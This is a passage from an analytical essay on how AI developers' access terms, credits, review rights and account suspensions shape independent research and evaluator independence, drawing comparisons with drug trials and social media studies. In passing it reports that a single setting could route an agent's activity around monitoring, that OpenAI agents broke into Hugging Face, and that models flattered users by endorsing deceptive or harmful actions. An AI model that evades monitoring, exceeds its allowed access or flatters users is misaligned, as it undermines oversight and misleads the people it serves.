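Universities have dealt with the same problem in medicine, where drug companies pay academics to test their products. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, funded Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper alternatives. Dong found the drugs equivalent. The contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and the company attacked the study as flawed. Dong withdrew the paper from a leading medical journal in January 1995, shortly before it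 was due to appear, and the journal did not publish it until 1997.

Most American medical schools now refuse such terms. When Michelle Mello and two colleagues surveyed 107 of them for a 2005 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. Universities commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to read a manuscript and ask the researchers to remove its confidential information, plus another month or two if it needs to apply for a patent. After that, the researchers may publish even if the sponsor dislikes the paper. Careful universities also state in the contract that the trial's results are not the sponsor's confidential information.

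Anthropic's usage-data pilot does fairly well by this standard. Anthropic listed its grounds for review and left the conclusions to the researchers, but it set itself no deadline. The researchers also had much less access to the data than medical journals expect. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data. Drug trials can allow that access because patients consent to take part and an ethics committee supervises the use of their records. Claude's users had not agreed to let Stanford academics read their conversations.

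Most medical schools would not accept a veto like the one Anthropic held, but never used, over METR's October review, or an approval requirement like OpenAI's in 2025. They would also reject the FrontierMath contract, because medical journals require authors to disclose who funded a study.

The comparison with drug trials fits the November assessment less well. In a drug trial, the company can usually keep secret how it makes a pill while the researchers report how many patients recovered. METR was studying Anthropic's internal research, so the company's secrets were the evidence. A rule that results are never confidential would have required Anthropic to publish details of how it trains its models, and the company would probably have refused to take part. Another difference is that a drug regulator can examine the full trial data even when journal readers can't. Mowshowitz's proposal to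 involve Congress would add a similar reader for AI research.

### Which grounds are defensible?

Prepublication review is easiest to defend when it protects user privacy, because the people in the conversations are not party to the agreement and a disclosure can't be undone. Privacy review still shouldn't cover findings about large groups, and Anthropic explicitly accepts this. For example, it would treat a cluster showing that many users ask how to cheat on their partners as a research result, not a breach of privacy.

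A developer also has good reason to keep instructions for causing harm out of a paper, as long as the paper can still report that the harm is possible. During a three-week test inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's activity around the company's monitoring. Publishing this before a repair would have helped attackers. The reason for secrecy largely disappears once the company has fixed such a flaw, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) now describes this one openly. A security clause should therefore expire after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

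Accuracy is a good reason to let the developer comment, since its staff know the system and outsiders make mistakes about it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI when they investigated how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They ended up spending six, Charnock and colleagues recount, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to let them clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

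But a review for accuracy becomes a veto if the developer decides what is accurate. Correcting "Claude Code" to "Claude.ai" is a factual matter, but it takes scientific judgment to decide whether 50 conversations justify the word "often", or whether a test was realistic enough to show how a model behaves in practice, and the company has an interest in the answer. The Synthroid dispute was also ostensibly about methods. The developer should be able to point out errors and publish a reply, but the researcher should decide what to change.

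"Confidential information" can be the broadest term, because in many contracts it means anything the developer hasn't published. Anthropic gives a narrower explanation in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it wants to protect information that is useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. That month, the company gave METR's team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

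Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a developer should be able to redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but never a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But unfavorable findings are often commercially sensitive, so a company can often truthfully give a commercial reason for redacting them. Evidence that a model deceives its users could lose the developer customers, and in November 2026 a damaging report could also have affected the price of Anthropic's shares, which were about to go on sale to the public.

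Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. If a developer insists on the right to block publication, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the public should still learn the purpose and dates of the work, which would prevent the developer from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed. An academic group can go further by agreeing with the developer on what is confidential before it sees any data. The agreement might list training methods, computing budgets and unfixed security flaws as confidential, and state that the model's answers, the researchers' measurements and the source of their funding are not.

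## Do the conditions change which questions get studied?

Prepublication review can affect only finished studies. Most of a developer's other conditions take effect earlier, when researchers are choosing a question, looking for funding or deciding whether an experiment is worth risking their account. If they drop a question at that stage, there is no redacted passage or withdrawn manuscript to show it, so the omission is much harder to notice.

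### Where questions drop out

| Stage | Conditions that act there | Questions about model behavior most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | Developers' control of usage data; the need to fit a program's priorities | How a product's design affects its users |
| Not funded | Discretion in awarding credits | Topics outside the developer's list; comparisons with rival models |
| Too expensive | API prices; the size and expiry of grants | Rare failures; long conversations; changes over several years |
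| Forbidden | Usage policies | How easily safeguards fail; what small models pick up from large ones |
| Avoided from fear | Suspension at the developer's discretion; unpublished thresholds | Self-harm, deception and other borderline subjects |
| Not published | Confidentiality agreements; redaction | Unreleased models; hidden reasoning; how users get around safeguards |

Researchers rarely propose questions they have no data to answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how social media companies gave outsiders some data on what people posted but very little on what the platforms showed them. Researchers therefore studied users' behavior more than the platforms' design. In a current collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four laboratories receive data about teenagers on Meta's platforms but may not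 request the specific content those teenagers saw. They can look for a link between use and well-being, but not for the effect of a particular kind of harmful post. Similarly, researchers who study a model through its API can't see how the public uses it.

Cost hinders the discovery of rare problems more than common ones. Suppose a model encourages a dangerous delusion in one of every 10,000 conversations of 20 exchanges. A group would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, which would cost about $60,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price. With $1,000, it could run 500 conversations and would have a 5% chance. If 20 groups each received $1,000, about 19 would honestly report finding no problem.

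Researchers can look up a ban and ask for authorization, but fear of suspension also affects work that the policy allows, particularly when several projects depend on one account. Suppose six people share an account, and one of them, a doctoral student, plans a study with a 3% chance of getting the account suspended. The student might accept that risk for a good paper, but the supervisor has to weigh it against the work of the other five.

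Researchers who expect a rejection may never apply, and those who expect a ban may never design the experiment. A developer could therefore approve every application it receives and still influence what people study, and this influence would not appear in its records.

### How honest papers can add up to a misleading picture

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers think of 100 sound studies of one developer's models, 50 of which are likely to flatter the developer. Each study has to get funding, go ahead despite the researchers' worries about their account, and get published.

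| | Likely to flatter | Not likely to flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 50 | 50 |
| Funded | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Not abandoned from fear | About 41 (90%) | 28 (80%) |
| Published | About 38 (95%) | About 24 (85%) |

About 62% of the published papers are favorable to the developer, although only half of the original ideas were. Nobody has falsified anything, and a reader who checked all the favorable papers would find no fault in them. Peer review can't correct the imbalance, because reviewers see one finished paper at a time.

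Funding matters most in this example. If the developer funded 90% of both groups, the flattering share would fall to 56%. If fear stopped only 10% of both groups and the other gaps remained, the share would fall to 59%. With different numbers, another factor could easily matter most, so the example can't show which reform would help most in practice.

### What researchers report

Longpre et al. (2024) give the most direct account of such choices, based on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who evaluate and red-team AI. They report that some researchers study less important risks because they don't know how a company or their own community will react. A researcher might test fairly harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more provocative images. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid research because they fear the consequences, whether or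 not they would be penalized.

Many researchers also wait until another group has tried a type of experiment, then copy its methods. In that case, fear means the question gets studied later, not that it goes unstudied. But a delay can matter when developers replace their models every few months, since the first careful study may appear after the public has moved on to another model.

Researchers in the discussions also complained of favoritism. They had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a backlog of applications and too few staff may partly explain this, but an unanswered application affects a doctoral student's plans in much the same way whatever the cause.

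This is useful evidence that chilling effects exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people they spoke to or how many described each problem. They were also arguing for a safe harbor, so colleagues with grievances may have had more reason to contribute. But they also note that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research, lacked access or were deterred by legal uncertainty. Those are the people most affected by the conditions. The sample could therefore make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

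No one seems to have since surveyed a representative group of AI researchers about which projects they dropped and why. Davidson and colleagues suggest interviewing affected researchers as a next step. Even a good survey would miss some of the influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of biomedical research agendas, warns that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices. For example, a student who has only seen jailbreaking papers about open-weight models may think it is normal to study only those models, and so would not report having avoided anything.

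### What publication counts can show

Longpre and colleagues also observed that most research of this kind concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers can download Llama 2 and attack it on their own computers, so they have no account to lose. OpenAI's models were popular because they performed well, had an API and were widely used by the public. Many researchers hesitated to red-team them, even though OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

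A later count of publications shows a similar concentration. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 19,619 papers, Google's in 4,793 and Anthropic's in 3,383. Among open-weight models, Meta's appeared in the most papers, at 15,126.

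If strict terms drove researchers away, more papers should have used Google's models, since Davidson and colleagues describe its rules as light touch. OpenAI seems more likely to lead because it had a head start. This is only a rough test. Dong and colleagues counted a paper that used GPT-4 to translate its data the same way as one that tried to jailbreak the model, so their counts show which models researchers use but not which questions they ask about them.

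Researchers also have scientific reasons for choosing an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that many experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can check only with information available for open-weight models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that researchers used Llama models most often, and notes that open weights let researchers fine-tune and adapt a model. Someone who picks Llama for these reasons might do so even if closed models had the most generous terms of service.

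Model choice also varies greatly with where researchers work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used a language model. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while the share using Qwen, a mostly open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 22.0%. After adjustment for other factors, 37.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China.

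Among papers that used a single model family, the share using Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. If researchers were generally switching models to avoid developers' terms, Western open-weight families such as Llama should have gained as well. Dunivin suggests that price, performance, language and platform availability all influence the choice of model. Access rules may still explain part of the Chinese pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China.

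The counts give clearer evidence about replication. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three companies, 71.6% used at least one version whose retirement the developer had announced by June 2026. About a third used one that the developer had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, the developers had shut down every such model, so nobody can now check those results by running the original experiment through an official interface. Dong and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

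Questions that take years to answer may also go unstudied, because researchers' resources can run out first. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings and found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. AfroBench, a set of tests covering 64 African languages, relied on credits from two providers. IrokoBench, another set of language tests, combined five short-term sources. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented computing access beyond the current project.

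A group with temporary funding can measure how well today's models handle Kiswahili, but it can't plan to repeat the test with every new release. Expiring developer credits are only part of the reason, because ordinary research grants also run out. Adan and colleagues chose projects with enough public documentation to analyze, so their sample omits projects that never found any resources.

### Evidence from sponsored research in other fields

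Medicine has the longest record of research on sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favorable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies had favorable results, for example, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

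Standard measures of a study's quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment.

The choice of question may explain part of the gap. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show whether a competitor's drug works better. An AI developer could produce the same effect by paying for tests of its new model against its previous one. But the choice of question can't explain the whole gap, because Cochrane also found that conclusions matched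 results less often in sponsored studies. This suggests that some authors interpreted their findings generously.

According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of 106 trials funded partly by industry. The funding may not have caused this difference, because companies may prefer to pay alone for trials of the drugs they are most confident about.

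Animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are one exception to the pattern. Independent studies found larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Sponsored papers still reached favorable conclusions more often (94.7% against 75.0%), but the comparison covered only 47 papers, so chance could explain the difference.

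There is less evidence on whether industry funding affects research topics than on whether it affects results. In one analysis that *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* discusses, 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry were about a lack of physical activity and 10% were about highly processed food. But *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded nutrition studies and others, although few studies disclosed industry funding. Earlier studies of universities' links with companies reached conflicting conclusions about whether those links skew academic agendas at all.

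A sponsor can influence a field without pressuring anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for funding researchers whose existing methods and opinions suit the sponsor, then leaving them alone. Drug companies, for example, supported scientists whose methods tended to show that medicines for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of them became prominent partly because of that support. An AI developer that preferred to give credits to researchers who viewed its models favorably could have the same effect, even if it never commented on their work.

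Social media research is a closer comparison, because the companies control both the product and much of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they averaged about half as many citations.

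One would expect this pattern if companies directed attention away from their products and toward users. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed researchers' priorities or the companies supported researchers whose priorities already suited them. Scientists who model platforms mathematically may also need less help from companies than those who run experiments with users, which would produce the same pattern.

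Studies of corporate funding in AI have mostly measured how common it is and how much attention the funded papers get. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Better equipment and stronger research teams could explain much of this gap. Still, if industry-funded work favors some questions, readers will encounter more of that work than its share of papers suggests.

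The data end in 2022, before most researchers had begun to study chatbots. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) continues to 2024, when more than a third of papers on natural language processing had an author from industry. Neither study measured whether the findings favored the companies. An academic who received $1,000 in credits would not count as an industry author, and might not mention the grant in a way that a funding database captures.

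The effect sizes from medicine can't simply be applied to research on AI models. A drug company often pays for an entire trial and helps to design it, while a credit grant covers only the bill for using the model and leaves the design to the researcher. A research group that pays full price has no sponsor, but it must still follow the developer's usage policy and can still lose its account. Sponsorship research offers little evidence about this kind of control over access, because a drug company usually can't stop an independent hospital from testing a medicine the hospital has bought.

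### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Critical research on closed models appears regularly, some of it in leading journals. Gorijavolu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, who found that leading models endorsed users' actions more often than human reviewers did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments, a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Developers probably didn't welcome this finding, but their rules didn't prevent it. However, many critical papers would appear even if the rules prevented others. In the invented example, 24 critical papers were published, and readers would have no way to know about the 26 that weren't.

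Developers support some research that is likely to produce bad news for them. OpenAI includes misuse and red teaming among the topics it funds. Anthropic says its partners in the usage-data pilot asked questions its own staff would not have thought of, which is plausible given the partners' expertise. Developers also benefit from learning about flaws before customers or courts do.

Journals and reporters may also prefer alarming results. Suppose that, in the invented example, 95% of the unflattering studies that passed the first two stages were published, but only 85% of the flattering ones. The flattering share would then be 56% instead of 62%. A strong enough preference could make unflattering studies the majority.

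Some questions would also be difficult to study even with the developer's permission. Gorijavolu and colleagues met five kinds of obstacle in their work on health chatbots, and terms of service were part of only one. Permission to run automated tests would not have solved three of the problems they described. They couldn't tell which signals about a user affected the answers, and they found no reliable way to score tone and omission. Simple factual questions produced stable answers, while flattery might emerge only in a longer conversation.

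### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers can't tell whether the conditions change which questions get studied by counting finished papers. The literature would look the same as in the invented example if researchers had started with 62 flattering ideas and 38 unflattering ones and completed them all. A better study would start with the ideas and randomly assign the conditions.

An independent funder could recruit 800 researchers and ask each to write down the three questions about a closed model that they would most like to answer. They would do this before hearing anything about money or rules, so the lists would record their tastes. The funder would then assign them at random to four groups of 200:

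| | Ordinary account rules | Written promise that the approved experiment won't cost them the account |
|---|---|---|
| Credits from the developer, which reviews the proposals | 200 researchers | 200 researchers |
| The same amount from an independent funder | 200 researchers | 200 researchers |

Each researcher would submit one proposal. Judges who didn't know which group the researcher was in would decide whether the study's likely results could embarrass the developer. If 50% of the 400 protected researchers proposed such a study but only 40% of the other 400 did, the account rules would probably be the cause. A study of this size would detect a gap that large about 80% of the time. A difference between the two rows would suggest that the source of the money affects what researchers propose. If all four groups proposed much the same things as on their original lists, the researchers' own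 taste would be the best explanation for their choices.

To measure the effect of cost, the funder could also randomly assign the researchers grants of either $1,000 or $20,000. Paying all of them would cost $8.4 million. The funder could instead pay a tenth of them, chosen by lottery, as long as everyone knew this in advance and had a reason to submit a serious proposal. It would then follow the funded projects for two years and record every experiment a team dropped and why, along with every result the team didn't publish.

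This experiment has two weaknesses. Researchers who guess its purpose may propose bolder studies than usual. It also needs a developer to agree to the written promise, and a developer willing to agree may already be one that researchers have little reason to fear.

A team could test for an effect without such an agreement by comparing how the topics of papers on Claude and on open-weight models shifted after Anthropic's November 2026 policy change. Suppose the share of papers about jailbreaking fell from 10% to 7% for Claude and from 12% to 11% for open-weight models. The extra fall of two percentage points might be due to the policy. The team would have to allow a year or more for papers to appear and rule out other causes, such as Claude becoming harder to jailbreak.

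The funding stage would be the easiest to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic could give an independent team the applications for credits they have received, both accepted and rejected. The team could have experts rate each proposal's quality and its potential to embarrass the company, without seeing the decisions, and then check whether potentially embarrassing proposals were accepted less often than others of equal quality.

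## How independent is a researcher whose access can be withdrawn?

A researcher who publishes a paper on a closed model usually wants to write another. The developer can refuse the next request for credits or data, and its standard contract allows it to end the account. The researcher therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer had no say over the first paper.

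### Seven parts of independence

A psychologist might write every prompt, keep every transcript and publish without review, but still rely on credits that the developer may not renew. The table therefore divides independence into seven parts and shows who controls each. In the table, "negotiated partner" means a university group working on terms like those of Anthropic's usage-data pilot. The entries are judgments based on the published terms.

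| Part | Ordinary paying user | Credit grantee | Negotiated partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Researcher | Shared: the question must fit the program | Shared: the developer checks each question |
| Design | Mostly researcher, within the usage policy | Mostly researcher, within the usage policy | Shared: the study runs on the developer's tool |
| Data | Mostly researcher: filters may block some answers | Mostly researcher: filters may block some answers | Developer, which selects, processes and redacts |
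| Analysis | Researcher | Researcher | Mostly researcher: the developer's model does the first sorting |
| Publication | Researcher | Researcher | Mostly researcher: the developer can object on listed grounds |
| Funding | Researcher | Shared: the developer pays for use of the model | Shared: the developer runs the tool |
| Future access | Shared: the developer can end the contract on 30 days' notice | Shared: credits need a new application, but the grantee can pay instead | Developer: more data needs a new agreement |

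Adding up the entries would be misleading, because the freedom to publish is no use to a researcher who can't get the data. Researchers with ordinary user access are the most independent but can answer the fewest questions about how people use the model. They can answer those questions as partners, but then they have the least control.

In their study of African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues similarly separate authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published documents don't show Kenya running any of the models. Kenya's staff are co-authors of the report, but this doesn't establish whether they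 could have repeated the test alone.

Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a developer's credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw them at its discretion. In the 12 African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the definition used, which requires that an independent evaluator be able to continue without a provider's approval. It is still a useful warning to grantees who assume that choosing their own prompts makes them independent.

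### The goodwill argument

According to the goodwill argument, a researcher may omit or soften a finding to keep the developer's favor, even if nobody at the company asks them to. Let *B* be what the researcher gains by publishing an unwelcome finding instead of omitting it, *V* the value of continued access, and *p* the probability that publication ends that access. Publishing leaves the researcher better off only if *B* is greater than *p* × *V*.

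A group that hopes to work with a developer's usage data for two more years might value that access at $200,000, and publishing a finding the developer would dislike at $30,000 in grants and recognition. If the group sees a 20% chance that publishing the finding would end the collaboration, it expects to lose $40,000 and gain $30,000. It would do better to leave the finding out unless it thought the risk was below 15%.

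The group could also publish the finding with a milder title and a more cautious discussion. If this lowered the benefit to $25,000 and the risk to 10%, the expected loss would be $20,000. The group would come out $5,000 ahead, which is better than it would do by publishing in full or staying silent. Every figure in the paper could still be correct, so a reviewer would have little to object to.

All of this can happen even if the developer never retaliates, because the group acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be far too high. A developer that would never punish a critic still benefits if researchers believe there is a 20% chance that it would. Because the group doesn't publish, it never finds out that it was wrong, and the developer can truthfully say that it has never withdrawn access over a finding. Adan and colleagues trace a version of this argument to the AI researcher Meredith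 Whittaker. In her account of "structural capture", researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access.

*V* depends on what else the group could use. If an open-weight model or a rival's model would serve for 70% of the planned work, losing access would cost the group $60,000 instead of $200,000. At the same 20% risk, the expected loss is $12,000, and the group should publish. A laboratory that studies flattery in language models can generally switch to another model fairly easily, but one that studies what teenagers ask ChatGPT can't, because only OpenAI has those conversations.

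The threat of losing access puts the least pressure on researchers with ordinary accounts and the most on those with negotiated partnerships. For researchers who receive grants of credits, the money itself adds little pressure. If a researcher fears a 20% chance of losing a $1,000 grant, the expected loss is $200, which is less than almost any publishable finding is worth. The researcher has more to fear if the whole account is at risk, or if the grant could lead to a fellowship or a collaboration.

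The formula leaves out conscience. Many researchers would publish a finding because it is true and the public should know it, even if doing so hurt them. But they may also lose access more often, so over time people who avoid trouble would make up a larger share of those who still have it.

### What happened to social media researchers

Academics who study Facebook and Twitter (now X) have depended on the companies for data since long before chatbots became popular. Three episodes test different parts of the argument.

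In spring 2020, Facebook (now Meta) began working with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed more than 500 hours of meetings. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it had only "independence by permission" and shouldn't serve as a model for later collaborations.

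The academics chose the research design, interpreted the results and decided how to frame the papers. They took no money from Meta, hired their own public relations team and refused to meet the company's. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

But Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data about individual users. It could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics invent new features to test. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees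 told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reported on July 27, 2023 that changing important parts of the algorithms had not swayed participants' political attitudes. Meta's researchers had expected these experiments to show the smallest effects and had recommended finishing them first. Many headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. The order also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyze than studies that combine several sources of data. Wagner nonetheless concluded, in a passage the University of Wisconsin-Madison quotes, that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected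 the academics' independence.

The academics did not behave as if they were afraid of Meta. When the company wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, the academics' leaders objected strongly, and Meta waited. Some of the academics later publicly disputed Clegg's interpretation, as did *Science*. In this case, Meta's influence came more from its control over data and priorities than from any fear among the academics of losing its goodwill. But they had no second project to protect, and none followed. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Post-API Age* that nobody had since carried out or even proposed a project with comparable arrangements.

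A separate team at NYU, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, ran the Ad Observatory, which collected political ads without Facebook's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with information on why Facebook had shown them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the team stop. The researchers continued, and on August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts, cutting off their access to its ad library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

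Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, an agency official wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Edelson said Facebook was silencing the team because its work drew attention to problems on the platform. Facebook's motive remains disputed, but other researchers could see that they might lose every tool attached to their accounts if they collected data independently, and that was enough to raise their estimate of *p*.

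In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), the company announced the end of free API access. The new prices ranged from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million, according to Mimizuka and colleagues. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that approved researchers could collect 10 million posts a month under the academic program Twitter introduced in 2021. At $5,000 per million, that volume would have cost $50,000 a month. The company closed the academic program in 2023. The change in API access ended many research projects and tools, including Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated.

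X raised its prices for everyone, whether or not they had criticized it, so nobody could have kept free access by withholding a finding. The goodwill argument doesn't explain this episode. Researchers may even be more willing to publish now if they think a company will probably end their access next year anyway, because they have less to lose. X's decision instead shows that a whole field can lose its data for business reasons unrelated to its papers.

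The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Facebook held the only complete records of what happened on Facebook, and researchers could not download a copy of the platform. A researcher who studies a language model creates the data by writing prompts, can often run the same prompts on competing models, and keeps the answers if the developer closes the account. Model developers also sell access to their models as their main product, whereas social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. Privacy is a smaller obstacle because a model's answer to an invented question does not reveal anyone's personal information.

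These differences largely disappear when academics want a developer's usage data. The conversations belong to real people, and the only company that holds them decides who may study them. Meta's election project is probably a better guide for these researchers than any comparison with ordinary API users.

### METR criticizes a company it depends on

In November 2026, METR disputed the section on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's August risk report, suggesting that the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR depends on Anthropic for internal data, so under the goodwill argument, we would expect it to go easy on the company.

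METR had much to lose if Anthropic withdrew its access. Brinsa reports that this access had exceeded METR's expectations that autumn, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

METR had also kept its access after earlier criticism. It found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and faulted the company's February risk report in May, but Anthropic still gave it the data for the November assessment and, in October, employee-like access for a team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto that team's conclusions. METR kept its access despite three critical findings within eight months, which is good evidence that *p* is low for METR.

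The November criticism is a weaker test of Anthropic's tolerance than it appears, because it was partly welcome. In September, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had urged AI companies to slow down, warning that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. METR's finding reflected badly on the August report but supported Amodei's argument. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that customers should avoid Claude would be a better test.

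METR is also an unusual case, with advantages that a doctoral student with a critical paper lacks. Its *B* is large because its reputation rests on candid judgments, and an evaluator suspected of hiding bad news would soon be of little use to anyone. It works with several developers, so its access to any one of them is less valuable to it. Anthropic had also publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, so expelling a well-known one after a critical report would have been embarrassing.

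*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that even METR is not independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

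The November review answers the charge that METR can't criticize Anthropic, but not the charge that it works there only with the company's consent. The formula also leaves out friendships. A researcher may hesitate to embarrass a friend even when no money or access is at stake, and a contract can do little about that.

New conditions could make evaluators more dependent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One measure under discussion would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but take away the evaluator's alternatives. If METR would lose half its access today by losing one developer, it might lose all of it under such a rule,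 and *V* would double.

Payment creates another form of dependence. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself prefers pooled or government funding. METR avoids the financial tie but still needs the company's permission to enter, so neither arrangement fully meets Anthropic's standard.

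### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

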